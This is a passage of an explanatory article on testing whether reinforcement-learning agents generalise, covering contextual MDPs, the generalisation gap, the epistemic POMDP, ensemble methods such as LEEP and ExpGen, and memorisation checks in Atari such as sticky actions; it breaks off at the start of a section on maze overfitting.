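# Testing whether learned agents generalise: randomised environments versus a single fixed environment

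## Fixed and randomised environments, and what it means to generalise

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, called the agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts on an environment, such as a game, a simulated robot or a maze. At each step, the agent receives an observation, picks an action, and gets back a new observation and a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and is now usually a neural network whose weights change during training. An episode is a series of steps from a start to an end, such as one attempt at the maze.

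The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode. Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Murphy calculates that with a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the shorter route gives a slightly higher return. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the traditional reinforcement learning problem assumes that the training and testing environments are identical. Atari video games, a classic benchmark, fit that assumption closely. Risi and Togelius (2019), in *Increasing Generality in Machine Learning through Procedural Content Generation*, point out that these games have fixed sets of levels and very little randomness, so an agent can overfit to the particular levels and their sequence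 of events. A high score could therefore come from skill at the game or from a memorised route through it.

### One maze and the program that makes mazes

Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, includes a maze game. A mouse starts in one cell of a square grid and earns a reward when it reaches a piece of cheese in another. A level is one particular arrangement of walls, mouse and cheese, and the generator is the program that produces levels. Procgen's maze generator uses Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with every cell walled in and removes walls in random order, skipping any wall whose two sides are already connected, until a path joins every pair of cells.

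The random order comes from a stream of random numbers, which the level seed determines, so the same seed always gives the same maze. Game developers relied on this long before machine learning researchers did. According to Risi and Togelius, the 1984 space game *Elite* fitted thousands of planets into 64 kilobytes of memory by rebuilding each star system from its seed at every visit. Researchers call the technique procedural generation, which *DiscoGen* (2026) defines as creating levels automatically from rules instead of designing each one by hand. Besides the level seed, a training run has its own random seed, which sets things like the network's initial weights. A test report has to state both seeds.

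In a fixed environment every episode uses the same level. In a randomised environment each episode uses a level drawn from a generator.

### The contextual MDP

The standard mathematical model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. To model many mazes, *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds on earlier work to define a contextual MDP, which adds a set C of contexts and a probability distribution p(c) over them. The full state becomes a pair (s, c), where s is the ordinary state, such as the position of the mouse, and c is the context, such as the level seed. Transitions, rewards, observations and the starting state may all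 depend on c.

The definition requires the transition function to give probability zero to any step from (s, c) to (s′, c′) where c′ differs from c. The context therefore determines the level when the episode begins and stays constant until it ends. This definition is still in use. *Before We Adapt* (2026) describes context as the long-term properties of an environment, which are fixed during an episode.

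If p(c) is 1 for a single context and 0 for all others, the contextual MDP reduces to an ordinary MDP, with the same maze in every episode. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) calls this a singleton MDP and writes it as |C| = 1. A fixed environment is thus a special case of a randomised one, which could instead include three mazes, 200 mazes, or every maze the generator can produce.

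The definition causes trouble in practice because it doesn't specify whether the agent observes the context. A mouse that sees the whole maze sees the walls but not the seed, while a mouse that sees only the next cell has to work out which maze it is in. Fixed environments also cause trouble because they can contain a good deal of chance. In *HRM-Agent*, Dang and Rawlinson (2025) trained an agent in a four-room maze whose walls never moved, but the start and goal were random in each episode and the one closed door could change at any step. The door belongs to the transition function because it changes within an episode. A tester can treat the goal as part of either the starting state or the context, and "fixed" means something different in each case.

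### The generalisation gap

Write R(π, M) for the expected return of a policy π in a contextual MDP M, averaged over the contexts that M allows. Kirk and colleagues define the generalisation gap as

GenGap(π) = R(π, training levels) − R(π, test levels).

Suppose an agent has memorised a route through each of 200 training mazes, scores 10 on every one, and averages 3 on unseen mazes. Its gap is 10 − 3 = 7. If the same agent is tested on the training mazes instead, its gap is 10 − 10 = 0. When the training and test levels are identical, the gap is zero for any policy, because both terms of the formula are the same quantity. (Measured values will vary around zero because each average comes from a finite number of episodes.) A single fixed environment used for both training and testing is the extreme case, so a gap of zero there is not evidence of generalisation.

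At the other extreme, training and testing both draw a fresh maze from the whole generator for every episode. Both returns are then averaged over the same distribution, so the expected gap is again zero. The test mazes are new this time, so the test return is informative even though the gap isn't. The gap is informative between these extremes, where the agent trains on a limited set of levels that it could in principle memorise.

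The generalisation gap should be reported with the training and test returns it is calculated from. A policy that acts at random will have a gap near zero, as Kirk and colleagues note, and a test set that happens to be easier can hide a real failure. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) gives an example from Heist, another Procgen game. After 8 million training steps, the agents averaged 4.42 on training levels and 2.88 on held-out levels, a gap of 1.54. Other agents, which trained for 25 million steps with more copies of the game in parallel, averaged 6.94 and 3.00, a gap of 3.94. The second gap was more than twice as large because those agents did better on the training levels, while held-out return was almost the same. Random play earned 3.15 on the same held-out levels, so neither group had shown any skill on new levels, and the first group's smaller gap does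 not count in its favour. Kirk and colleagues recommend test return as the main measure and the gap as a supplement, which seems right.

### Three tests that often go by one name

An older meaning of "generalisation" in reinforcement learning is coping with unfamiliar states inside one environment, such as a corner of a known maze that the mouse has never visited. Murphy distinguishes this from generalising across environments and considers both important. The tests below concern generalisation across levels and differ in where the test levels come from.

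**Testing on the training levels again** measures how well the agent learned what it practised. If it fails here, it has not learned the task, and there is little point in asking whether it generalises. But an agent could get a high score purely by memorising the levels.

**Unseen levels from the same generator.** The agent meets mazes that Kruskal's algorithm produced from seeds kept out of training. Memorised routes don't help, but whatever is typical of the generator carries over, such as the usual maze size, the look of the walls and the density of dead ends. The test is zero-shot, meaning that the agent gets no practice on the test levels and its weights stay fixed. A new seed can still produce a level seen in training, especially when the mazes are small. A three-by-three grid, for example, has only 192 possible mazes without loops. Choosing and checking the held-out set therefore takes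 separate work.

A set of test levels can be out of distribution even when the training generator could have produced every level in it. In *Performative Thinking?* (2025), models were trained only on mazes from Wilson's algorithm, which makes every loop-free maze on the grid equally likely. They were then tested on mazes from other algorithms, including Kruskal's and a depth-first search that carves forward until it hits a dead end. Wilson's algorithm could also have produced any loop-free maze from these algorithms, but each kind of maze appears with a different frequency.

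*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) defines separate sets of contexts for training, in-distribution evaluation and out-of-distribution evaluation. A claim that an agent "generalises" should specify which set it is based on. Success on unseen mazes from the training generator does not show how the agent will perform on other kinds of maze, and levels can differ in kind in many ways.

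### Four combinations of training and testing

Training can use a fixed or a randomised environment, and so can testing.

| Training | Testing | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The same fixed level | How well the method finds good behaviour in one known level; memorisation counts as success |
| Fixed | Randomised | How much of what the agent learned on one level carries over to others |
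| Randomised | Randomised | Whether the method can learn a policy that copes with the generator's levels, provided the test levels are unseen |
| Randomised | Fixed | How a broadly trained policy does on one level of particular interest |

In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) tested every combination of training and test environment on six control tasks. The environments differed in their physics settings. In CartPole, where a cart must keep a pole upright, the fixed version had a pole length of 0.5, and the randomised version drew a length between 0.25 and 0.75 for each episode, along with a push force and a pole mass. A third version used more extreme values to test agents beyond the training range. Each agent trained for 15,000 episodes and was then scored on the percentage of 1,000 test episodes in which it met a set goal.

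With PPO, a widely used training algorithm, and a simple network, the average success rate was 78% for agents trained and tested on the fixed version and 71% for agents trained and tested on the randomised version. Agents trained on the fixed version usually did much worse on the randomised one, and worse still on the extreme one. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the success rate was 86% when training and testing were both fixed and 40% when both were randomised. This 46-point difference is not a generalisation gap, because it compares different agents with different training and includes the difficulty of learning a broader task along with any other effects. To measure how much one agent loses on new levels, the tester has to keep the agent the same and change only the levels.

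Randomised training with fixed testing gets the least attention of the four combinations and gave the oddest result. Packer and colleagues found that agents trained in varied environments sometimes beat agents trained in the fixed environment, even when both were tested in the fixed environment. Their explanation is that variation can stabilise training enough for the algorithm to find a better policy.

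A low score in the randomised–randomised cell is also ambiguous. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports that agents trained on generated levels of a fixed difficulty made no progress in a game called Frogs. Earlier work had found that two standard algorithms learned nothing on a single Frogs level in a million steps. The agents had no skill to generalise, and the variation between levels cannot fully explain why.

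Equal scores can also mislead. Dang and Rawlinson's agents reached the goal in about 99% of episodes both in the four-room maze and in an environment with a new arrangement of walls in each episode. An agent could succeed in the four-room maze by learning a good route for every start and goal. The second environment was designed to have so many possible mazes that an agent was unlikely to learn a route for each, so the 99% score there is much stronger evidence of planning.

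### Two senses of "opposite verdicts"

People who say that fixed and randomised tests disagree may have either of two situations in mind.

A single trained policy can do well in the fixed setting and badly in the randomised one. Cobbe and colleagues produced this result deliberately by training agents on a fixed sequence of Procgen levels. Every episode began at the first level, success led to the next, and failure ended the episode, which roughly imitates training on Atari. In most games the agents became competent on the first several levels. The researchers then tested the same agents, with their weights unchanged, on random sequences of levels and found that they had learned almost nothing about the games' levels in general. Both results come from the same agent, so memorisation is the obvious explanation to suspect.

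The ranking of two learning methods can also flip when a researcher trains each one afresh in a fixed environment and in a randomised one. Henaff and colleagues compared two forms of exploration bonus, an extra reward during training for reaching states that are new to the agent. A global bonus measures novelty over the whole of training, and an episodic bonus measures it within the current episode. On a task of crossing rooms with lava walls, with one map for all of training, the global bonus earned an average reward of 0.99 and the episodic bonus 0.83. With three maps, the global bonus earned 0.59 and the episodic bonus 0.92. With a new map every episode, they earned 0.00 and 0.87. Each figure averages five training runs, and the global bonus's lead on the single map is modest because the episodic results varied widely there (a spread of 0.23). The lead was larger on a different single-map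 task, made of corridors with dead ends, where the global bonus earned 0.96 and the episodic bonus 0.10.

No agent in that comparison moved from one setting to the other. The global bonus's 0.00 came from agents that failed to learn the task while training on constantly changing maps, so it isn't evidence of overfitting. If a policy does much worse on new levels, the obvious fix is to change the levels it trains on, whereas if the ranking of methods reverses between settings, the remedy is to compare them in the setting where they will be used.

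### When a fixed environment is the right test

Sometimes an agent will be used in only one environment. A policy that exploits every peculiarity of that environment is then a good policy, and a randomised test would penalise the agent for lacking an ability it does not need.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) is an extreme case of training in a single fixed environment. It continues to train a language model by reinforcement learning in an environment that consists of one open problem, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. The model only has to solve that problem. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, a question in combinatorics, the method lowered the best known upper bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876. In a competition to speed up a piece of graphics-processor code, its solution ran in 1,161 microseconds on one chip, compared with 1,371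 for the best human entry. Neither performance on held-out problems nor average return was relevant, since one excellent solution was enough and the policy had no further use.

Most agents do have a use beyond training, and for them "the same environment" is a stricter condition than it sounds. Kirk and colleagues treat a simulation of a building and the building itself as different contexts. An agent that trains in a simulated warehouse and then works in the real one has therefore changed level, even though the two share a name and a floor plan, and its score in the simulator is a score on its training level.

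## Why a policy can win in a known environment and lose in new ones

One policy can score higher than another on the training level but lower on new levels. A maze small enough to work out by hand shows how this happens.

### A maze with five junctions

The maze is a corridor with five junctions. The agent turns left or right at each one, a wrong turn ends the episode, and five correct turns earn a reward of 1. There are 2⁵ = 32 levels, one for each sequence of correct turns, and the generator picks each with equal probability. A number at the entrance identifies the level, and an arrow at every junction shows the correct turn.

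One policy has trained only on level 7. It ignores the number and the arrows and replays the five turns that solve level 7, so it always succeeds there. It fails on every other level, and the generator produces level 7 in one episode out of 32, so the policy's success rate on random levels is 1/32, or 3.1%. Another policy follows the arrows but misreads each one with a probability of 5%, independently of the rest. It needs five correct readings, so it succeeds in 0.95⁵ = 77.4% of episodes, on level 7 and on every other level. The replaying policy therefore wins in the fixed environment and loses in the randomised one.

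More training levels help the memoriser. Suppose a policy stores the turns for N levels, recognises those levels by their numbers, and guesses at every junction of any other level. Five guesses are all correct with probability 1/32, so the average success rate over all 32 levels is

N/32 + (1 − N/32)/32.

At N = 24, the memoriser's overall success rate is 75.8%, slightly below the arrow follower's. At N = 25, it rises to 78.8% and exceeds the arrow follower's, even though the memoriser still succeeds only 3.1% of the time on the seven levels it has not stored.

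| Policy | Levels it trained on | Levels it did not train on | All 32 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replays level 7 everywhere | 100% | 0% | 3.1% |
| Follows arrows | 77.4% | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| Stores 24 levels, guesses elsewhere | 100% | 3.1% | 75.8% |
| Stores 25 levels, guesses elsewhere | 100% | 3.1% | 78.8% |
| Stores 25 levels, follows arrows elsewhere | 100% | 77.4% | 95.1% |

The memoriser's lead at N = 25 comes entirely from testing on levels it trained on, which make up 78% of this generator's output. That share soon becomes negligible as the generator grows. With 20 junctions there are 1,048,576 levels. The arrow follower succeeds in 35.8% of them, and a memoriser would have to store about 376,000 levels to match it.

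In the last two rows of the table, both policies have memorised the same 25 levels and have a perfect training score, yet one succeeds 25 times as often as the other on new levels. Memorising did no harm to the policy that also had a sensible way to act on levels it had not memorised. But maximising return on the training levels does not favour that policy over the other, and it favours both over plain arrow following, which scores 77.4% in training.

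### The zookeeper and the map

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a subtler way to fail than replaying stored turns. A robot zookeeper has to find and feed the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the windows of all the enclosures, which finds the otters in 95% of zoos, or it can look at a hand-drawn map that unambiguously identifies the otter enclosure and go straight there.

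In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly. Using the map then succeeds 100% of the time and peeking 95%, so an algorithm that seeks the highest training return settles on the map. In a new zoo, the robot has to read an unfamiliar map. If it misreads 30% of new maps, it succeeds only 70% of the time, 25 percentage points less than if it had peeked. With enough training zoos, it would read more than 95% of new maps correctly, and the map would become the better choice everywhere. The right strategy therefore depends on how many zoos the robot trained on.

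A better image classifier narrows the loss, but as long as it fails on more than 5% of new maps, peeking remains the better strategy. The training return never reflects those failures because they don't occur in the training zoos. For this reason, Ghosh and colleagues place the fault in the objective, and argue that this is not ordinary overfitting that better network design could fully repair.

### Guessing the same image again and again

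To isolate the problem, Ghosh and colleagues turned image classification into a game with repeated guesses. In each episode, the agent sees one picture from FashionMNIST, a collection of small images of clothing in ten classes. A correct label ends the episode with a reward of 0. A wrong label gives a reward of -1, and the agent has to label the same picture again, up to 20 guesses in total.

In one experiment, an agent trained on 10,000 images with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action and picks the highest. The agent started with a record of every possible guess on every training image, to rule out poor exploration as the cause of any failure. The policy it learned either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong label until time ran out, because its choice depended only on the image, which didn't change between guesses.

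The researchers compared this DQN agent with two variants. One makes the same first guess as DQN, then guesses at random. The other tries each label once, from the one it considers most likely to the least likely. All three performed equally well on the training images, where the first guess is right and no second guess is needed. On new images, DQN did worse than both variants.

Agents with equally accurate classifiers can earn very different returns. In an invented example, the agent's first guess is right for 90% of new images. If it keeps repeating the wrong label on the other 10%, it loses 20 points on each, for an average return of −2. Guessing at random after the first error raises the average to about −0.88. Ruling out labels it has already tried raises it to −0.5 even if the agent has no idea which of the nine remaining labels is likelier, and to −0.1 if its second guess is always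 right.

In ordinary classification, an agent gets one guess, so its best choice is the most likely label. In a sequential task, the agent can try again after a mistake, but a policy trained to be right the first time has not learned to use further attempts. Ghosh (2021) gives the example of a maze in *Why generalization in RL is difficult*, a plain-language account of the same work. The agent sees the whole layout and takes the step it considers most likely to lie on the shortest path. If that step runs into a wall, the agent is in the same position with the same view, so it walks into the wall again.

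Suppose a wrong turn in the five-junction maze now leads to a dead end from which the agent can return, and a misread arrow looks the same at every visit. A policy that only follows arrows still fails in 22.6% of mazes, because it repeats its mistake. A policy that follows arrows but takes the other branch after a dead end finishes every maze, with 0.25 wrong turns on average. Even an agent that can't read arrows finishes every maze this way, with 2.5 wrong turns on average.

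### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh and colleagues treat the agent's ignorance about new levels as if it were a hidden part of the environment. They call the resulting model an epistemic POMDP. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent sees only part of the state. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, so more training levels would reduce it.

1. Start with a prior P(M), which assigns a probability to every environment M that could be the true one. Each M is a complete contextual MDP, with rules for all levels.
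2. Let D be the evidence from training, meaning how the training levels behave. Bayes' rule combines the prior with D to give a posterior P(M | D). The environments that remain plausible agree about the training levels but can disagree about the rest.
3. At the start of each episode, draw one environment M from the posterior, and then a starting state from M.
4. The agent acts in M until the episode ends. It sees the ordinary state s but never M.

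The full state is the pair (M, s), and the agent observes only s. After action a, the state moves from (M, s) to (M′, s′) with probability T_M(s′ | s, a) if M′ = M, and with probability zero otherwise. The reward is r_M(s, a).

M resembles the context c of a contextual MDP, but c selects one level, whereas M is a hypothesis about how all levels work. In the guessing game, the context is the picture, which the agent can see, and M is one complete assignment of labels to pictures. With unlimited training images, only one assignment would fit the data, so the agent would have no uncertainty left about M.

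Proposition 5.1 in the paper connects this construction to testing. Write J_M(π) for the expected return of policy π in environment M, and J_po(π) for its expected return in the epistemic POMDP. If the true environment comes from the prior P(M), then

J_po(π) = E[ J_M(π) | D ].

The right-hand side is the expected return at test time, given the training data D. After the agent has seen D, the true environment has the distribution P(M | D), so the expected test return is the average of J_M(π) over that posterior. In each episode of the epistemic POMDP, the agent acts in an environment drawn from the same posterior, so its expected return is the same average. The best policy in the epistemic POMDP therefore has the highest expected test return of any policy.

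The proposition depends on the prior being right. It also concerns an average over plausible environments, so it does not guarantee a good score in the real one. No one can compute the posterior for a task with image observations. The proposition is best read as a definition of what an algorithm would have to maximise to generalise as well as its evidence allows.

In the maze, this explains why the bottom row of the table is better than the row above. After training on 25 levels, the agent has seen 125 arrows, all of which pointed the correct way. Either arrows always point the correct way, or the match was a coincidence and the arrows on the remaining levels carry no information. Following arrows on a new level succeeds 77.4% of the time under the first hypothesis and 3.1% under the second, while guessing succeeds 3.1% of the time under both. Following them is therefore better than guessing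 if the first hypothesis has any chance of being true. The training levels contained evidence for following arrows, but acting on it did not increase the training return.

Optimal policies in a POMDP generally need memory, because earlier events in the episode carry information about the hidden part of the state. Without memory, the best policy may have to act at random. Suppose an agent must guess what a picture shows until it is right, and it assigns probability 0.8 to a T-shirt and 0.2 to a coat. With memory, it guesses T-shirt and then, if that is wrong, coat, for an average of 0.2 wrong guesses. Without memory, always guessing T-shirt fails forever in a fifth of cases. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best memoryless policy chooses each label in proportion to the square root of its probability, which here means guessing T-shirt two times in three. This policy averages 0.8 wrong guesses,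 compared with 1.0 for choosing labels in proportion to their probabilities.

### How bad the best training policy can be

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a policy that is optimal for one of the plausible environments can have an arbitrarily low expected return at test time. Their proof uses two environments with two actions. "Stay" always gives a reward of 0. "Switch" gives a reward of 1 per step in environment A and −c per step in environment B. Environment B has a small posterior probability ε.

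Always switching is optimal in A, which has probability 1 − ε, and its expected reward per step is (1 − ε) − εc. With ε = 0.01 and c = 199, this is 0.99 − 1.99 = −1, while a policy that chooses by coin flip gets −0.5. So a policy that is optimal in 99% of the plausible environments does worse than chance, and a larger c makes it worse without limit. The loss can be "arbitrarily bad" only because c can be arbitrarily large. In a maze where the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, no policy can get less than 0, so the loss can't exceed 1.

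Another of their constructions shows that finding the optimal policy for each plausible environment and combining them does not solve the problem. Two environments, A and B, are equally likely, and there are now two kinds of switch. The first gives a reward of 1 in A and −2 in B, and the second gives −2 in A and 1 in B. Each has an expected reward of −0.5 per step, so the best policy without memory always stays and earns 0, although staying is not optimal in either environment. An agent that can remember its rewards tries one switch, with an expected reward of −0.5, and learns from the result which one to use for the rest of the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, this earns 98.5 on average.

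Adding randomness everywhere doesn't solve the problem either, because it helps where the agent is uncertain but hurts elsewhere. Yet many algorithms, including the usual versions of PPO, reward a policy for keeping some randomness in its actions. Ghosh and colleagues consider a tree of left-or-right choices where the goal is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right. If the agent ends in the wrong place, it returns to the top. The best memoryless policy picks a side at random at the first choice and then keeps going that way, so each attempt succeeds half the time. In a tree with 20 choices, a policy that also deviates 10% of the time at each later choice succeeds in only 6.8% of attempts.

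*Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to language models that reason in steps. In its example, four candidate answers are equally likely to be correct. A policy that ignores feedback commits to one of them and earns 1/4 on average, while a policy that rules out failed candidates earns 1. The ratio between the two grows exponentially with the depth of the candidate tree. In the proof, the adaptive policy receives a reward signal after each candidate and no penalty for extra attempts. This setup favours the adaptive policy because, as Zhang and colleagues note, the reward is not available at test time, and the trained model has to infer whether an attempt has failed.

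### LEEP and what it gained

Since the true posterior is impractical to compute, Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with a method called LEEP, short for Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP. LEEP randomly draws several overlapping sets of training levels and trains one policy on each with PPO. The differences between the sets represent the differences between plausible environments. The training objective also penalises each policy for differing too much from the combined policy.

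LEEP combines the policies by taking the highest probability that any member gives to each action and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If all four members choose left with probability 0.9, so does the combined policy. If three choose left with probability 0.9 and the fourth chooses right with probability 0.9, the combined policy picks each direction half the time, whereas a plain average would go left with probability 0.7. The agent therefore acts decisively only when its members agree, and otherwise tries different actions.

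Ghosh and colleagues trained LEEP with four policies on 200 levels of each of four Procgen games. They chose these games because earlier work had found large generalisation gaps in them. Over five training runs, LEEP had clearly higher test returns than PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's test return fell during training to below that of its initial random policy, while LEEP's did not decline in this way. An ensemble without the penalty also beat PPO, but by less than LEEP did.

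*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) later compared LEEP with PPO on all 16 Procgen games, using 200 training levels and 25 million training steps. On unseen levels, LEEP scored 6.6 out of 10 in Maze, against 5.6 for PPO, and 4.5 in Heist, against 2.4. But LEEP did better than PPO in only three of the 16 games and worse in the other 13, sometimes by a wide margin. In Miner it scored 1.1, against 7.8 for PPO. It also scored only 1.9 on Miner's training levels, against 11.3 for PPO, so it had failed to learn the game in the first place. This may be partly because LEEP divides the same amount of experience among four policies, although doubling the training did not help in Miner. The results are stronger evidence against LEEP as a general-purpose method than against the theory behind it.

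Zisselman and colleagues' method, ExpGen, is a better test of the theory because it changes what the agent does when it is uncertain. They train ten policies to earn reward and another, using a kind of exploration bonus, to visit as many different states as possible within an episode. At test time the agent follows the reward-seeking policies when enough of them agree (six out of ten in Maze) and otherwise explores for a short, random number of steps. On new levels, ExpGen scored 8.3 in Maze and 7.4 in Heist. In Maze, all three methods had scored about equally well on the training levels (9.1 for PPO, 9.4 for LEEP and 9.6 for ExpGen), so the large differences appeared only on new levels, as in the image-guessing game.

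Two of their control experiments help to explain why. An ensemble that took random actions when its members disagreed scored 6.2 in Maze, well below ExpGen, so the quality of the exploration matters. PPO with memory scored 5.4, slightly worse than PPO without it. In theory the agent needs memory, but ordinary training doesn't reward it for using that memory to recover from mistakes. In an experiment with hidden walls, a policy with memory solved 85% of its 128 training mazes but did no better than a random policy on new ones, evidently because it used its memory to work out which training maze it was in.

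After training on 200 mazes, the exploring policy lost 1.7% of its training score on new mazes, while a reward-seeking policy lost 38.8%. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that reward singles out a particular behaviour in each level, which the agent can memorise, whereas exploring is much the same wherever the goal is. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) applies this idea to learning from human demonstrations in Maze, Heist and a robot peg-insertion task. Demonstrators who lacked some of the information about the task had to search for the solution, and policies that imitated them generalised better than policies that imitated fully informed experts.

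A gain from an ensemble is not in itself evidence for the epistemic POMDP. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) train several new networks to copy a trained agent, then average their outputs. The average can do significantly better than the original agent on unseen levels. They prove, under strict assumptions, that a larger ensemble comes closer to ignoring irrelevant differences, such as the angle from which a robot arm approaches its target. This explanation involves no search or recovery at test time. Some of LEEP's advantage could have the same source, but ExpGen's margin over an ensemble that acts at random is harder to explain that way.

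### When training away from the test environment helps

*The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2025) reports cases in which training an agent in the test conditions was not the safest choice, although it should be if agents fail because training differs from testing. The title comes from tennis, where practising indoors, out of the wind, might prepare a player better for an outdoor match than practising outdoors.

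One study used simple versions of PacMan, Pong and Breakout, small enough for a computer to list every state and the probability of every transition. Before each noisy game, the researchers added random noise to these probabilities, which made possible some moves that the normal rules forbid. The layout and the set of states stayed the same. One group of agents trained and was tested with noise, while the other faced noise only in the test. The main experiments used two classic algorithms that keep a table with a value for each action in each state, and averaged the results of 500 agents after 1,000 training episodes each.

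In several of the 60 variants of the games, agents trained without noise scored higher in the noisy test than agents trained with noise. The same happened with more meaningful changes, such as ghosts that could teleport. Bono and colleagues also found the effect with DQN in PacMan.

This result contradicts the rule of thumb that it is always best to train an agent where it will be tested. It is consistent with the claim by Ghosh and colleagues, which is about the policy that is best for a limited set of training levels. No policy can beat the best policy for the noisy games in those games, so if agents trained without noise win there, the agents trained with noise must have fallen short of the best policy. The experiment therefore compares how well two kinds of training work within a limited number of episodes.

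Noise can slow learning, as the five-junction maze shows. Suppose the agent trains and is tested only on level 7, and 5% of its turns go the wrong way by accident. The best route is the same with and without accidents. That route always succeeds in training without noise but fails in 22.6% of attempts with it, so an agent trained with noise needs more episodes to be sure of the route. After only a few episodes, an agent trained without noise is more likely to have found it. If it has, it will succeed in 77.4% of noisy tests, the most any policy can achieve there.

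That advantage should disappear when noise takes the agent to states it never saw in noise-free training. Bono and colleagues' comparison of exploration partly supports this. Where the two groups had tried nearly the same actions in the same states, the noise-free group did as well or better. Where their experience differed more, the group trained with noise tended to do better. However, the correlation they report alongside this comparison has the opposite sign from the one their definitions imply, so the explanation is less certain than the effect.

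Packer and colleagues found nearly the reverse, that varied training sometimes gave better results in a fixed environment. In both cases the training conditions affected how well the algorithm learned, separately from how similar they were to the test. But Bono and colleagues' main experiments cannot show how training without noise affects performance on new layouts. A table of values has no information about states the agent has never visited, so an agent that relies on one would have to start from scratch in a new maze.

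## Checking whether a high score in one fixed environment is memorisation

In the five-junction maze, a policy that replayed five stored turns got a perfect score on level 7. A tester who saw only that score could not have told the policy apart from an excellent maze solver. Atari research had the same problem for years because the standard version of each game ran identically every time.

### Replaying actions without looking at the screen

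The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is software that lets agents play dozens of Atari 2600 games. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that the console had no source of randomness. In the original ALE, each game began in the same state, and the same series of actions always had the same result. An agent could therefore score well with an open-loop policy, which follows a fixed series of actions whatever appears on the screen, rather than a closed-loop policy, which chooses each action in response to what it observes.

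Some of these researchers wrote an algorithm called the Brute to exploit this. It builds a tree of the histories of actions and observations it has tried. In a deterministic game, trying an action once after a given history shows exactly what follows, so the Brute can work backwards from the ends of the branches to find the best route so far. It then follows that route, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. It treats every history separately, so it never applies what it learned in one situation to a similar one.

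In 2015, Bellemare and colleagues reported that the Brute, an algorithm with no capacity to generalise, had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games. The count depends on the scoring method. When Machado and colleagues averaged scores over the last 100 episodes after 50 million frames of play, the Brute beat DQN in two of five games. Even so, it had done better than DQN in some of the games that researchers used to measure general competence.

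### Sticky actions, random starts and do-nothing moves

Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions as the standard remedy. The game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If the agent chooses action a_t, the game executes

A_t = a_t with probability 1 − ς, and A_t = A_{t−1} with probability ς,

where A_{t−1} is the action it executed one frame earlier. The stickiness ς is usually 0.25.

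If each change of action has a 25% chance of being delayed, a stored series with 20 changes has a 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, chance of running without any delay. After the first delay, the rest of the series no longer matches the state of the game. An agent that watches the screen is affected much less, because a new action takes effect only a third of a frame late on average, and most Atari agents already hold each action for four frames.

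| Game | Brute, no stickiness | Brute, sticky | DQN, no stickiness | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute did little better than random play, while DQN's scores barely changed. Random play earns about 210 in Asterix, 68 in Seaquest and 148 in Space Invaders, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025). Machado and colleagues trained each method from scratch with sticky actions, so their results compare learning methods. The results do not show how an agent trained without sticky actions performs when they are added, which is what someone checking an existing score needs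 to know.

Other researchers had varied the starting state instead. One method begins each game with a random number of do-nothing moves, or no-ops, often up to 30. Another, called human starts, has the agent take over at a point from a recording of a person's game. Everything after the start remains deterministic, and Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well. If the number of no-ops ranges from 0 to 30, there are at most 31 starting states, and an agent can memorise a series of actions for each. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, no-ops have no effect. Human starts also make scores hard to compare, since an agent that joins a game of Pong near the end can't win the full 21 points.

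Random actions break up memorised sequences, but they can also ruin good play. In Q*bert, a single wrong hop sends the player off the pyramid. Sticky actions do less harm there because an agent near the edge can choose to do nothing and will probably stop in time.

*Dopamine* (2018), a widely used research framework, turned sticky actions on by default. Scores typically fell, but Rainbow, an improved form of DQN, still outscored DQN. Open-loop scores can still appear in papers on individual games. *Where It Breaks* (2026), a study of an agent that plays Pac-Man, warns that an earlier system called HRA memorised successful action sequences in its maximum-score experiment, and that these sequences do not generalise.

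### Ten mazes learned by heart

A closed-loop policy can also memorise, by recognising a level from the screen and recalling what to do there, as the policy with 25 stored levels did in the five-junction maze. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) tests for this kind of memorisation in a small maze game.

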